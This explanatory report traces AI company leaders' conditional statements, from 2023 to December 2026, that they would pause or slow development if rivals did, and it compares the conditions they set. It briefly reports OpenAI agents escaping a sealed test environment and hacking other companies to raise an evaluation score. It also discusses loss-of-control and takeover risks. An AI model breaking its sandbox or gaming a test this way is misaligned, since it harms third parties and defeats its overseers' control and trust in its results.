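# AI company leaders' statements that they would stop if all their rivals stopped

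## The companies, the case for building first, and the offer to stop

At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, the Bloomberg journalist Emily Chang said that some people wanted a pause in AI development to give regulators and society time to adjust. She asked Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate one if he knew that every other company and every country would pause. Hassabis answered "I think so", and added that it would take a kind of international cooperation that was hard to achieve. According to Nonzero's *Which AI Titan should you root for?*, a newsletter essay from that week, Dario Amodei, who runs the rival company Anthropic, said roughly the same at another Davos event: slowing the race would be better for the world, but geopolitics made it unrealistic.

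A conditional offer is a statement by a company or its leader that it would stop or slow down if its rivals did too. Anthropic published one on 4 June 2026 in *When AI builds itself*, an essay on using AI to develop AI. The company wrote that "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause" if developers had a reliable way to check on one another and others at or near the frontier verifiably did the same.

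Hassabis's answer matters because AI companies usually defend their work by saying that somebody else would do it otherwise. A leader who would welcome a general stop has conceded that he is building at least partly in response to rivals. His disagreement with people who want a ban is then mostly about whether anyone can bring about such a stop. The concession is limited, though, because Chang asked only what he would advocate, not whether Google DeepMind would halt its own training runs when its rivals did. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, whose board and executives would have a say in that decision.

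### What the companies are building

A frontier developer trains AI models that are at or near the highest level of capability. As of December 2026, the strongest are Anthropic, led by Amodei; OpenAI, led by Sam Altman; and Google DeepMind, led by Hassabis. Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceX, which now owns the AI company xAI, also compete at or near the frontier. Chinese developers are some months behind. At Davos, Hassabis said he thought ByteDance was the most capable of them and put the gap at perhaps half a year.

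All of these companies sell chatbots and coding tools, but their leaders describe a larger aim. In remarks that the Stanford Graduate School of Business published in June 2026, Hassabis spoke of building the ultimate tool for science. Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) describes "powerful AI" as a model that is smarter than a Nobel laureate in most relevant fields, can do anything on a computer that a remote worker can, and can work alone for days or weeks. The hardware that trained it could then run millions of copies, each at ten to a hundred times human speed. Amodei calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", and he wrote in January 2026 that it might be only one or two years off. Campaigners for a ban prefer the word "superintelligence", which means AI that outperforms the best humans at virtually all intellectual tasks. A system that met Amodei's whole description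 would meet that definition or come close to it.

Company staff talk most about the danger of losing control of AI. They tie it to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their more capable successors. Anthropic reported in June that its model Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged in May, while people still chose most of the research goals. Today's models occasionally act against their developers' intentions. According to the essay, if models came to design their successors, such faults could compound, becoming more frequent and less understood until people lost control.

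According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its own agents had broken out of a sealed test environment, got online and hacked at least two other companies to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. The damage was small, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a similar swarm of agents might be able to take over the entire internet with a persistent network of hijacked machines.

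Some estimates from inside the companies are much higher. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reported in September 2026 that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the risk that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. He considered the risk from current models low. His figure is a personal judgement that nobody can check, but it comes from a senior employee of a company that is still building AI.

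### The builder-first argument

The builder-first argument for continuing is that someone will build superintelligence anyway, so it is better that a careful developer gets there first. Anthropic sets out a version of it at more length than most in *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its models to behave. Anthropic admits there to occupying "a peculiar position" because it develops AI while thinking that AI might be among the most dangerous technologies in history. It calls this "a calculated bet". If powerful AI is "coming regardless", the company would rather have developers who care about safety at the frontier than leave it to others.

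Amodei's essays of September and November 2026 fill in the steps. Laid out as premises, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. Powerful AI is coming, whatever any one company does.
2. How much harm it does depends heavily on who builds it and how carefully they go about it.
3. A careful developer at the frontier makes the rest of the field more careful too.
4. A careful developer that stays out gives up this influence and prevents nothing.
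5. The speed that its participation adds to the race does less harm than its influence prevents.

Conclusion: a careful developer should build, and should try to stay near the front.

Amodei calls the mechanism behind the third premise a "Race to the Top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he says that when a recruit joins Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks the recruit to tell the companies they turned down. After a few such messages, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. He also rejects a cruder version of the argument, that the point is to finish safe AI before somebody else finishes unsafe AI. On his account, a careful company does good mainly by example and market pressure, and it can do some of that from second or third place.

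Amodei defends the fifth premise least. He grants that being ahead "also accelerates the field", and replies that Anthropic's track record validates the strategy overall. But he is a chief executive judging his own company, and nobody can observe the comparison he needs, which is with a world in which Anthropic never existed.

But the premise that matters most for the offer to stop is the first, that powerful AI is coming whatever one company does. Without it, the other premises no longer support the conclusion. If nobody else is building powerful AI, a careful company that builds it has no reckless rival to counteract, and the company itself creates whatever risk the AI carries.

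Each company can also defend the premise that the technology will arrive without it by pointing to its rivals. Anthropic can point to OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and each of those two can point to the others. Each may well be right about its own case, but together the companies are describing their own decisions as if they were a fact about the world, and the premise stays true as long as they all act on it. A company that offers to stop if the others do partly admits this, because it is saying that its reason for building depends on their continuing.

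In November Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes safe development is possible. Only the first of these reasons depends on what rivals do. Someone persuaded by the other two would still have reason to build after every competitor had quit, which is part of why it is uncertain whether the argument would hold under a ban that binds everyone. Amodei adds in passing that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Unlike the offer to stop if rivals do, this promise depends on the company's own view of the danger and does not mention competitors.

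### The Statement on Superintelligence

The best-known demand for a ban came three months before the Davos exchange. On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, released a one-sentence Statement on Superintelligence. Its signatories call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is "broad scientific consensus" that development will be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in".

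The statement had an unusual mix of signatories. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) highlighted the Duke and Duchess of Sussex, the political strategist Steve Bannon and Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind today's AI. The AI Safety Newsletter counted more than 50,000 signatories from both the left and the right, including five Nobel laureates. In polling that circulated with the statement, which readers quoted under plex's forum post *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025), 64% of respondents thought that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe, and 5% supported the status quo of fast, unregulated development. Those numbers suggest that the demand for public support is more than a formality, though people may answer differently once the technology exists.

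The institute warns of lost jobs, lost liberties and threats to national security as well as extinction. It also objects that companies are pursuing the technology without guardrails, oversight or broad public consent. It does not oppose AI as such, and says that AI tools could help people flourish.

The Statement directly challenges the builder-first argument, whose first premise is that superintelligence is coming regardless. That premise would be false if a prohibition worked. But the Statement is a single sentence, and it does not specify who would judge when scientists agree, how public support would be tested or how the ban would be enforced. It therefore gives readers who think such a ban is impossible no reason to change their minds.

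### Pause, pacing and prohibition

Company leaders and their critics often talk past each other because they use different words for different acts. Three of these need keeping apart:

- A pause is a temporary stop to the training of more capable models. Existing models stay in use, and training starts again when the agreed period ends or the parties are satisfied.
- Pacing slows the growth of capabilities without stopping training. The companies have used the word since July 2026.
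- A prohibition is a legally binding ban on developing superintelligence. It applies to everyone and lasts until stated conditions are met.

Campaigners asked for a pause in an open letter in 2023. One signatory of the 2025 Statement, writing in Asia Times, stressed that the new text called instead for a global ban. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models of the time were too weak to teach anyone much about controlling stronger ones. He compares it to studying human psychology by running experiments on bacteria. He sees far more use for extra time now, but he proposes pacing, which he says "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Under his plan, companies would take adequate time to make each model safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had.

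The word "pacing" spread through "Pacing the Frontier", a statement published on 28 July 2026. More than 1,200 employees of frontier developers signed it, Nolan reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing AI development, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The blogger thezvi writes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the choice of word helped the letter work, since people could sign it without endorsing a pause or a shutdown. One company's version of pacing became a little clearer at the end of November, when Amodei announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve future AI, as The Straits Times reported in *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). He said the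 delay could grow over time.

A prohibition is narrower than a pause because companies could still train models that fall short of superintelligence. But it is also much more demanding, because under the Statement's terms it would last until scientists and the public were satisfied, whereas developers who agree to a pause can also agree to end it. So a leader who offers to "slow down or temporarily pause" has not offered to accept a prohibition, and one who supports pacing may not have offered to pause.

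### Two readings of the offer

Taken at face value, a conditional offer to stop means that whoever makes it would prefer that everyone stop but sees no use in stopping alone. Anthropic says of its own position that a pause by one company "would change who the front-runner is" but would accomplish much less than a joint one. The employees who signed the July statement also describe intense competitive pressure on each company and country not to slow down unilaterally. Axios likens the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, though both would prefer that both stop. If the companies are in that position, saying openly that they would stop if their rivals did is a sensible first move.

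A less charitable reading is that the offer deflects criticism by letting leaders blame their rivals when asked why their own companies carry on. Nonzero called Hassabis's reply "a pretty easy thing to say", because nobody expected all the other players to agree any time soon. After Anthropic's June essay, the AI researcher Gary Marcus, quoted in Outlook Business, accused the company of wanting people "to talk about an option they don't actually plan to take", and linked this to its expected stock market listing. Karpf, in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), allows that Amodei's concern may be genuine but points out that Anthropic was winning the race when he called for the whole field to slow.

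A leader can mean the offer and also find it convenient. The offer has never been tested, because the rivals have never all stopped, so a leader's conduct is better evidence of sincerity than the statement itself. A leader who wants all the rivals to stop has reason to spend money and give up some of the company's lead to bring that about, while one who only needs an answer for critics can do nothing.

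## What the leaders have said, 2023 to December 2026

### The letters of 2023

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI developers to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include all the key actors, so the request already contained the condition that company leaders now set. According to *What open letters have been written about AI safety?*, some top researchers backed the letter, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, but the only AI company leader to do so was Elon Musk, who announced his own AI company, xAI, a few months later. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis declined to sign.

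Hassabis has since explained why. He said that only the people who signed would have stopped, that a pause was useless unless the whole world joined it, including China, and that it was unclear who would have monitored it. He also thought a pause could make matters worse. During a ten-year moratorium on AI, engineers would keep building better chips and bigger data centres, and by the end a gifted programmer working at home might have as much computing power as a data centre once had. The race would then restart among far more people than in 2023, when there were at least only a few leading developers and their heads all knew one another.

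A pause that everyone joined would resolve Hassabis's complaint about the companies and countries that had not signed, but it would resolve his worry about hardware only if it was short or also covered chips. He did not mention that worry in his answer at Davos three years later, as Nonzero reproduced it.

Amodei gave a different reason in September 2026. He wrote that a pause "made little sense" in 2023 because the models of the day were too weak to learn much from. On his account, a universal pause then would have achieved about as little as a partial one. By 2026 he thought that even one or two extra years before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. These views are consistent, but he gave his explanation three years later, so it is weak evidence of how he would have answered in 2023 had he been asked whether he would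 stop if all his rivals did.

On 30 May 2023, two months after the pause letter, the Center for AI Safety, a California nonprofit, released a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. TIME named Altman, Hassabis and Amodei among the signatories and described the statement as the most unified yet from the heads of the leading companies. Meta did not sign. Hassabis signed, though he would have liked an extra line about the benefits of AI. Signing committed no one to anything, which probably explains why people who had not signed the pause letter signed this statement.

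### The hunger strikes of September 2025

Protesters demanded an explicit conditional offer. In early September 2025 the activist Guido Reichstadter began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco, calling on the company to stop outright. Michaël Trazzi followed his example outside Google DeepMind's office in London, but he only wanted Hassabis to state publicly that the company would stop developing frontier models if all the other major AI companies agreed to do the same.

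Trazzi's request is a useful standard for judging later statements because it specifies a speaker (the company's leader), an act (halting development) and a condition (that the other major companies agree). Google DeepMind would have had to halt only if its rivals agreed, which made the request hard to refuse on commercial grounds. Neither Hassabis nor Amodei answered publicly at the time.

### Davos, January 2026

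Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, came closer four months later, in the week of 19 January 2026. New Savanna's *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026), a blog post that reproduces part of Nonzero's essay, gives the exchange at some length. Chang asked him to imagine that all the other big AI companies in the world were willing to pause, then asked, "Would you advocate for that?"

After saying "I think so", Hassabis described collaboration rather than a pause. He said his dream had always been that developers would work together as they approached artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human mental abilities. He pictured an international counterpart to CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, where the best minds in the world would take "the final steps" together, and philosophers, social scientists and economists would help decide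 what people want from the technology. Researchers there would still be building AGI, but jointly and more slowly, so his full answer supports a halt less than "I think so" might suggest by itself.

Hassabis also made the condition harder to meet. Chang had asked about companies, but Hassabis answered that a pause by one company, one nation or even the whole West would be "no use unless the whole world agrees". He then softened this a little by suggesting that the agreement might cover only minimum standards, which he did not specify.

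Hassabis's answer in the Davos interview falls short of Trazzi's demand. He said that he would advocate a general pause, but he did not say that Google DeepMind would take part in one. He may simply have been answering the question Chang asked. But Google DeepMind has not made this position company policy.

Amodei's remarks at Davos that week, which Nonzero only summarized, were even vaguer. He expressed a preference about how the world should go but did not commit to what Anthropic would do.

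### Anthropic's statement of 4 June 2026

In June, Anthropic made the first conditional offer to come from a company rather than its leader. It published the offer under the names of Marina Favaro and co-founder Jack Clark, and used "we" throughout. Axios described Anthropic as the first frontier lab to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause.

The company's offer begins "If such systems existed", meaning systems that would let developers confirm that others around the world had stopped or slowed, and would keep a bad actor from using the slowdown to jump ahead in secret. The company then says "we expect that" it would slow or pause if others verifiably did the same. This is a forecast of its own behaviour rather than a promise, a difference that could matter legally if the company didn't slow down.

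Elsewhere in the same essay, Anthropic says a meaningful pause would require several well-resourced developers in several countries to agree to stop under the same conditions, with each able to check on the others. They would also need to settle beforehand what triggers the pause, what ends it and who rules on disputes. This is less than the worldwide agreement Hassabis asked for, but Anthropic does not say how many developers would be enough or name any.

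The company's one unconditional promise was that its research arm, the Anthropic Institute, would study how to build the systems that a credible pause requires, and that it would organise discussions with policymakers, researchers and other AI companies.

Newspapers made the statement sound stronger than it was. The Week's *Can we really put the brakes on AI development?* reported that Clark had called for a global freeze in AI development. Clark and Favaro had written that it would be good for the world "to have the option" of slowing or pausing, which is not the same as saying when to do so. Clark told the BBC that the industry had "a gas pedal but it doesn't have a brake pedal".

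### "Pacing the Frontier", 28 July 2026

In July, employees across the industry took up the idea of first building a way to slow down. In their open letter, which thezvi reprinted in full in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, the signatories note that the companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. They see a real risk that capabilities will then accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They argue that industry, government and society "may need the option to buy time", but that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and the world lacks the tools to slow everyone at once. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the means to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

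The number of signatories grew after the letter was published. A copy of the list that akrolsmir saved that evening (*Pacing the Frontier*, 2026) has 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. The largest groups worked at Anthropic (533), OpenAI (330), Google (191) and Meta (62), while hardly anyone from Musk's company signed. The total had reached 1,224 by the time thezvi wrote about the letter, and the programmer Simon Willison later put it at 1,324. One reader, cited by thezvi, estimated that about 10% of Anthropic's staff had signed, against some 3% at OpenAI and 2% at Google. These percentages rely on rough staff totals from LinkedIn, but the gap between Anthropic and the others is too wide for that to matter much.

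Amodei was the only chief executive of a leading developer among the prominent signatories. His co-founders Clark, Jared Kaplan, Chris Olah and Benjamin Mann also signed. Other signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and chief research officer, Mark Chen; Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, Jasjeet Sekhon, and Anca Dragan, who leads work on safety and alignment there; and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao.

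None of these people offered to stop if others did, and the letter contains no such promise. Its signatories also disagree about how they would want to use the tools. In comments that thezvi collected, one OpenAI employee wrote "I'm not in favor of stopping", while another, Micah Carroll, thought the world might soon urgently want either a coordinated slowdown or an indefinite ban on AI development. Peter Wildeford, who heads policy at the AI Policy Network and had talked to many signatories, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause". Signing the letter is therefore good evidence that someone fears an uncontrolled acceleration, but it reveals little about what they would accept to prevent it.

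OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter as companies. OpenAI wrote that at some point AI development might accelerate so much that "the world will need to pace the rate of AI advancement", and that it hoped to contribute to US government-led work on the tools. Anthropic said it supported the petition and noted that its chief executive had signed. In their endorsements, neither company said what it would do with its own models if such tools existed, though Anthropic had already said this in June.

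Altman is not among the prominent signatories, but he spoke in favour of the idea the next day. According to Axios, he told reporters at the Capitol that he had talked with White House officials about "the need to pace it as the models get more capable", and that OpenAI had helped shape the petition's wording. On the podcast *Invest Like the Best* he said that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society has time to harden itself against new capabilities. This was about a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken out of a test environment, which he said was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". Both remarks were about AI development in general, and he did not say in either what OpenAI would do if its rivals slowed.

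Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, spoke against tight controls on AI on the day that his chief scientist signed. He told the New York Times, in remarks quoted in The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, that the rival labs' discourse was "overwhelmingly filled with doom" and that tightly controlling AI would mean "abandoning our values". The other leaders had said that they would like to slow down but could not do it alone. Zuckerberg objected to the controls themselves, so a promise from every rival to accept them would not resolve his objection.

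### Amodei's essay and the endorsements of 12 September 2026

OpenAI set out a fuller company position in early September. Its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, said in a post quoted in ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) that the company would work with other frontier developers on safety whether or not governments helped. It would also argue for international approaches to "determining when and how development should slow or stop". On slowing or stopping, OpenAI promised advocacy, as Hassabis did at Davos, but its official post used the word "stop", which its chief executive has mostly avoided.

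That same week Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had signed the July letter, resigned with a warning about the danger of AI to humanity. A few days later, on Saturday 12 September, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. His central sentence is an appeal to the whole industry: "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." Amodei gave two reasons for writing it then. AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, because AI systems were doing more of the work of building their successors, and the OpenAI incident in July had shown him what a swarm of misaligned agents could do. He proposed three steps:

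1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier developer gives a team of outside assessors, from an organisation such as the testing group METR, ongoing access like that of an employee. The assessors check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished product. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks.
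2. **Democratic coordination.** Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this is legally difficult for competitors to do and would need government support.
3. **Global coordination.** The United States and other democracies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as that is possible, and take seriously the difficulty of checking compliance.

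Admitting embedded evaluators is the only one of these measures that Anthropic committed to whatever its rivals did. It also called on governments to require the same of other companies. The limits on the rate of progress depend on other companies, and the global agreements depend on governments.

Amodei also ranked the agreements that democracies might seek with authoritarian governments by difficulty. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) lists a ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as producing biological weapons, as the easiest, followed by a shared requirement to test models before release and then a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement. Amodei argued that a country that slows from extremely fast to only somewhat fast progress loses little strategic advantage and may gain a great deal of safety, and he compared such a limit to Cold War treaties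 that capped the number of missiles but left each side able to deter the other.

The essay is a plan for slowing down together, and a rival could agree to all three steps without ever stopping a training run. Anthropic had said in June that it expected to slow or temporarily pause, but in September Amodei said that "pacing" did not mean a halt. He presented it partly as a way to gain time without giving up commercial advantage or the American lead.

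Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reported that the four biggest AI labs, long bitter competitors, endorsed a slower pace of development within nine hours that Saturday. Murphy (2026), in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*, reported the first two endorsements, from Altman and Musk, that afternoon. Hassabis, by then chair of Google DeepMind (Isaac, 2026), followed. Isaac's article, *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development*, reported that all three men agreed in social media posts on the need for a slower pace. Musk's support stands out because so few of his employees had signed in July.

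Hassabis was the most guarded of the three. He wrote that the details needed refining but that the "direction is correct", according to Hindustan Times' *After Musk and Altman, Google DeepMind founder backs Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026). That wording leaves him free to reject any particular step, and it comes from a personal post, not a statement by Alphabet.

Altman called embedded evaluators a "great idea" and said that OpenAI would admit them too, ABC News reported. He welcomed a federal framework for safety standards but said that OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for 'Pacing' AI Development* (2026) reported that in a post on Sunday he said he expected the shift towards safety to have drawbacks but thought it worthwhile. He made clear that pacing did not mean stopping.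 Progress would still be rapid, he wrote in the post, which ABC News also quotes, but "it should be slower than it otherwise could be".

Altman wrote in his post that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness". That is in tension with a conditional offer to stop, because a company that says it would stop if its rivals stopped is giving competitive pressure as its reason for carrying on. Altman could reconcile the two by arguing that OpenAI's present pace is fast without being reckless, but he would need to say where recklessness begins, and he did not do so in the post.

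### The leaders who resisted in September

Not all the leaders agreed. Zuckerberg again pushed back against a coordinated slowdown, ABC News reported on 16 September, and some technology leaders bristled at the suggestion that their companies could not ensure safety on their own. Zuckerberg's is the clearest refusal among the heads of companies that compete at or near the frontier. If Meta counts as one of the rivals that would have to stop, which is disputed, his refusal alone leaves every other leader's condition unmet.

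Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, was blunter. On 15 September he and Amodei both spoke at a conference in San Francisco, where Amodei repeated his call for a slowdown. Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026) excerpts a Guardian report in which Huang's advice was to "run as fast as you can". Nvidia sells the chips that most frontier developers use to train their models, so it would lose business in any real slowdown. Huang's refusal matters less directly than Zuckerberg's, because nobody has said they would stop only if Nvidia did. It matters more if Hassabis was right that pausing AI while chips kept improving would leave the world worse off.

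### 30 November to 6 December 2026

On 30 November, Altman introduced a new idea in a post on X: "We need limits on how smart superintelligence can get relative to people" (quoted in Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*). The limits could rise as safety measures earned more confidence and as human abilities grew. In an OpenAI blog post the same day, he called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". Together, the two posts describe a ceiling on capability that rises over time, which is different from both pacing and a pause. Altman did not make any of this depend on what OpenAI's competitors do, and he did not say that OpenAI would respect such a ceiling by itself.

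Amodei published an essay on the same Monday, setting out steps that Anthropic would take alone. In November he had also called a pause infeasible and undesirable. Then, on Sunday 6 December, he made the most direct conditional statement any of the leaders has made. International Business Times' *Top AI Companies Keep Urging Caution With Its Development* (2026) has the longest extract from his X post. He wrote that neither Anthropic nor the American AI industry should pause unilaterally, but his answer to "a truly global, verifiable pause that included China" was "yes, we should do it". He said "we should try" even though he thought such a pause was very unlikely to happen and even less likely to last for long.

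The post is firmer about stopping than Anthropic's June statement, because it drops the words "we expect". Its condition is also stricter, since it requires the whole world to stop, and names one country, where the June statement required only "developers at or near the frontier" to stop. The post is less clear about who "we" are. Amodei had just mentioned Anthropic and the US industry, so he may mean either, both, or everybody. "Should" expresses a judgement about what would be right, which is not quite a statement that Anthropic would do it. Still, someone could reasonably hold him to the post, since it would be very odd for him to endorse a global pause and then keep his own company out of it.

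Reuters' *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026) reports that Amodei believes a global pause would give researchers one or two more years, if not longer, to work on making AI safe. He had hoped in September that pacing would do the same.

He did not expect to get it from a pause, though. In the same post he described a global slowdown with several causes, which he considered more realistic. Democracies would set the pace of their own developers through strong regulation. Export controls on chips, better security at the labs and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on the outputs of another developer's model) would hold China back enough to let democracies do this. China would also slow itself somewhat because AI threatens the Communist Party's hold on politics, and the two sides would negotiate restraint in a few areas, such as hotlines for incidents.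 Much of this plan works by slowing China whether or not it agrees, which is in tension with an invitation to pause together. A Chinese official who read the whole post might well conclude that he was less serious about the invitation than about the rest of the plan.

Amodei's condition requires the agreement of Chinese developers, but none of their heads was among the leaders who answered his essay. The four companies that endorsed a slower pace in September are all American-owned. American executives' estimates of whether China would join a pause, including Amodei's "very low", are therefore guesses about people who have neither made a matching offer nor turned one down.

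In the same week, in an episode of the *a16z* podcast released on 6 December, Altman said that humanity was "on the eve of the singularity", the point at which AI advances too fast for people to understand or control. *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* (Sanders, 2026) quotes him as saying that his confidence that nothing would go wrong for people with full recursive self-improvement was "not super-high", so he expected limits to be necessary on "how fast and how far" it may go. He said he found this hard to accept as a "natural-born tech accelerationist". He also said that such limits seemed more important to him than letting everybody use new models before companies use them for automated research. This sounds like an indirect criticism of Anthropic, which had just announced a waiting period of that general kind.

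Reporters differ on who would set the limits that Altman wants. According to Sanders, Altman thinks governments will have to cap how intelligent AI may become relative to people. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sam Altman says the singularity is near*, reports that he wants the AI labs to agree on common limits to how fast AI can improve itself. He may well want both. Either way, he was asking for a rule that binds everyone, and he did not go as far as Amodei had in writing on the same day. Altman has said that AI development should go slower, that it needs limits and that OpenAI will let evaluators in, but he has not said in any of these remarks that OpenAI would stop if its rivals did.

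### The statements in order of date

The table lists each speaker's conditions separately from what the speaker promised to do. "None stated" means the remark did not depend on what rivals do.

| Date | Speaker and office | Setting or question | Key words | Condition | Promised act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 March 2023 | Elon Musk, later head of xAI | Signs the Future of Life Institute's open letter; Altman, Amodei and Hassabis decline | Pause of at least six months | All key actors take part, verifiably | None for a company of his own |
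| 30 May 2023 | Altman (OpenAI), Hassabis (Google DeepMind), Amodei (Anthropic), chief executives | One-sentence statement on extinction risk | "a global priority" | None stated | None |
| Week of 19 January 2026 | Hassabis, chief executive | Chang asks whether he would advocate a pause if all the other big companies were willing | "I think so" | The whole world agrees, at least on minimum standards | To advocate it |
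| Week of 19 January 2026 | Amodei, chief executive | Another event at Davos | Known only in paraphrase: slower would be better | Geopolitics would have to allow it | None |
| 4 June 2026 | Anthropic, as a company | Essay on AI that builds AI | "would slow down or temporarily pause" | Systems for verification exist, and others at or near the frontier verifiably do the same | To slow or pause, as an expectation |
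| 28 July 2026 | Employees of frontier developers, Amodei among them | "Pacing the Frontier" letter | "the option to buy time" | None stated | None; they ask the US government to support work on tools |
| 28 July 2026 | OpenAI, as a company | Endorses the letter | "the world will need to pace" | AI development accelerates too much | To contribute to work on the tools |
| 28 July 2026 | Mark Zuckerberg, chief executive of Meta | Remarks to the New York Times | "abandoning our values" | No condition would do | Refuses |
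| 29 July 2026 | Altman, chief executive | Reporters' questions at the Capitol | "the need to pace it" | Models become more capable | None |
| Early September 2026 | OpenAI, as a company, through Chris Lehane | Post on safety policy | "slow or stop" | Compatible international approaches | To advocate them |
| 12 September 2026 | Amodei, chief executive | Essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* | "We must slow the pace" | None for embedded evaluators; agreement among companies and governments for the rest | To admit evaluators, and to seek joint limits |
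| 12 September 2026 | Musk, head of SpaceX | Post on social media | Agrees on a slower pace | None stated | None |
| 12 September 2026 | Hassabis, by then chair of Google DeepMind according to Isaac | Post on social media | "direction is correct" | Details need refining | None |
| 12–13 September 2026 | Altman, chief executive | Posts on social media | "slower than it otherwise could be" | None stated | To admit evaluators and accept the cost of pacing |
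| 15 September 2026 | Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia | Conference in San Francisco | "run as fast as you can" | No condition offered | Refuses |
| 16 September 2026 (reported) | Zuckerberg, chief executive | Response to calls for a coordinated slowdown | Known only in paraphrase: pushes back | No condition offered | Refuses |
| 30 November 2026 | Altman, chief executive | Post on X and OpenAI blog post | "limits on how smart superintelligence can get" | None stated | None |
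| 6 December 2026 | Amodei, chief executive | Post on X | "yes, we should do it" | The pause is global and verifiable and includes China | To back a pause, and to try for one |
| 6 December 2026 | Altman, chief executive | *a16z* podcast | "how fast and how far" | Limits that apply to everyone | None |

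## Which rivals would have to stop, and how anyone would know

Company leaders have set at least four different conditions for slowing or stopping. The conditions differ mostly in who else would have to join, and therefore in who could prevent a pause by refusing.

### Four versions of the condition

Hassabis set the broadest condition when he said at Davos that the whole world would have to agree. Read literally, this would let any government block a stop, as could any company with enough chips to train a large model, even one that has never been near the frontier. Any country could also refuse the minimum standards that he thought might be enough.

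Anthropic's June offer depends only on developers "at or near the frontier", so any one of them could block it. How many there are depends on what counts as near. In *America and China*, a November 2026 essay in Freedom Frequency, the writer Dan Wang puts the leading American developers six to nine months ahead of their Chinese counterparts. By his estimate, no Chinese company would have to stop if "near" means within three months, but the best of them would if it means within a year.

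Amodei needs only companies in democracies to agree to the limits on speed in his September plan. China can't block that agreement, but any large American developer can, and so can the US government. In Leicht and Singer (2026), *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, a discussion from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Anton Leicht explains that Washington would have to remove legal barriers to coordination between competitors and then write the industry's consensus into law, so that nobody could back out. Some people think the president could instead use antitrust law to stop the companies from coordinating.

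Even two companies would find it difficult to stop together. In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, Martin notes that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wants to slow down without some assurance that the other won't take advantage. When he wrote, in September 2026, both were preparing to go public at valuations above a trillion dollars, and investors might well punish whichever slowed down first.

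Amodei's condition, stated on 6 December, is a global, verifiable pause that includes China. Either Washington or Beijing could block such a pause, and no group of companies could bring it about. A promise from the heads of the Chinese developers would not be enough either. Wang points out that they work under a state that cowed the technology entrepreneur Jack Ma in 2020 and could do the same to them, so they could hardly make such a promise without Beijing's approval.

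### How breadth empties the condition

Suppose that a pause needs *n* actors to comply, and that each complies with probability *p*, independently of the others. Then the probability that all of them comply is *p* multiplied by itself *n* times, or *pⁿ*. If each actor is 90% reliable:

- 5 actors all comply 59% of the time (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59);
- 12 actors all comply 28% of the time (0.9¹² ≈ 0.28).

About five American companies are at or near the frontier. Adding the main Chinese developers and a few others easily brings the total to twelve. For a 90% chance that all twelve comply, each would have to be about 99% likely to comply.

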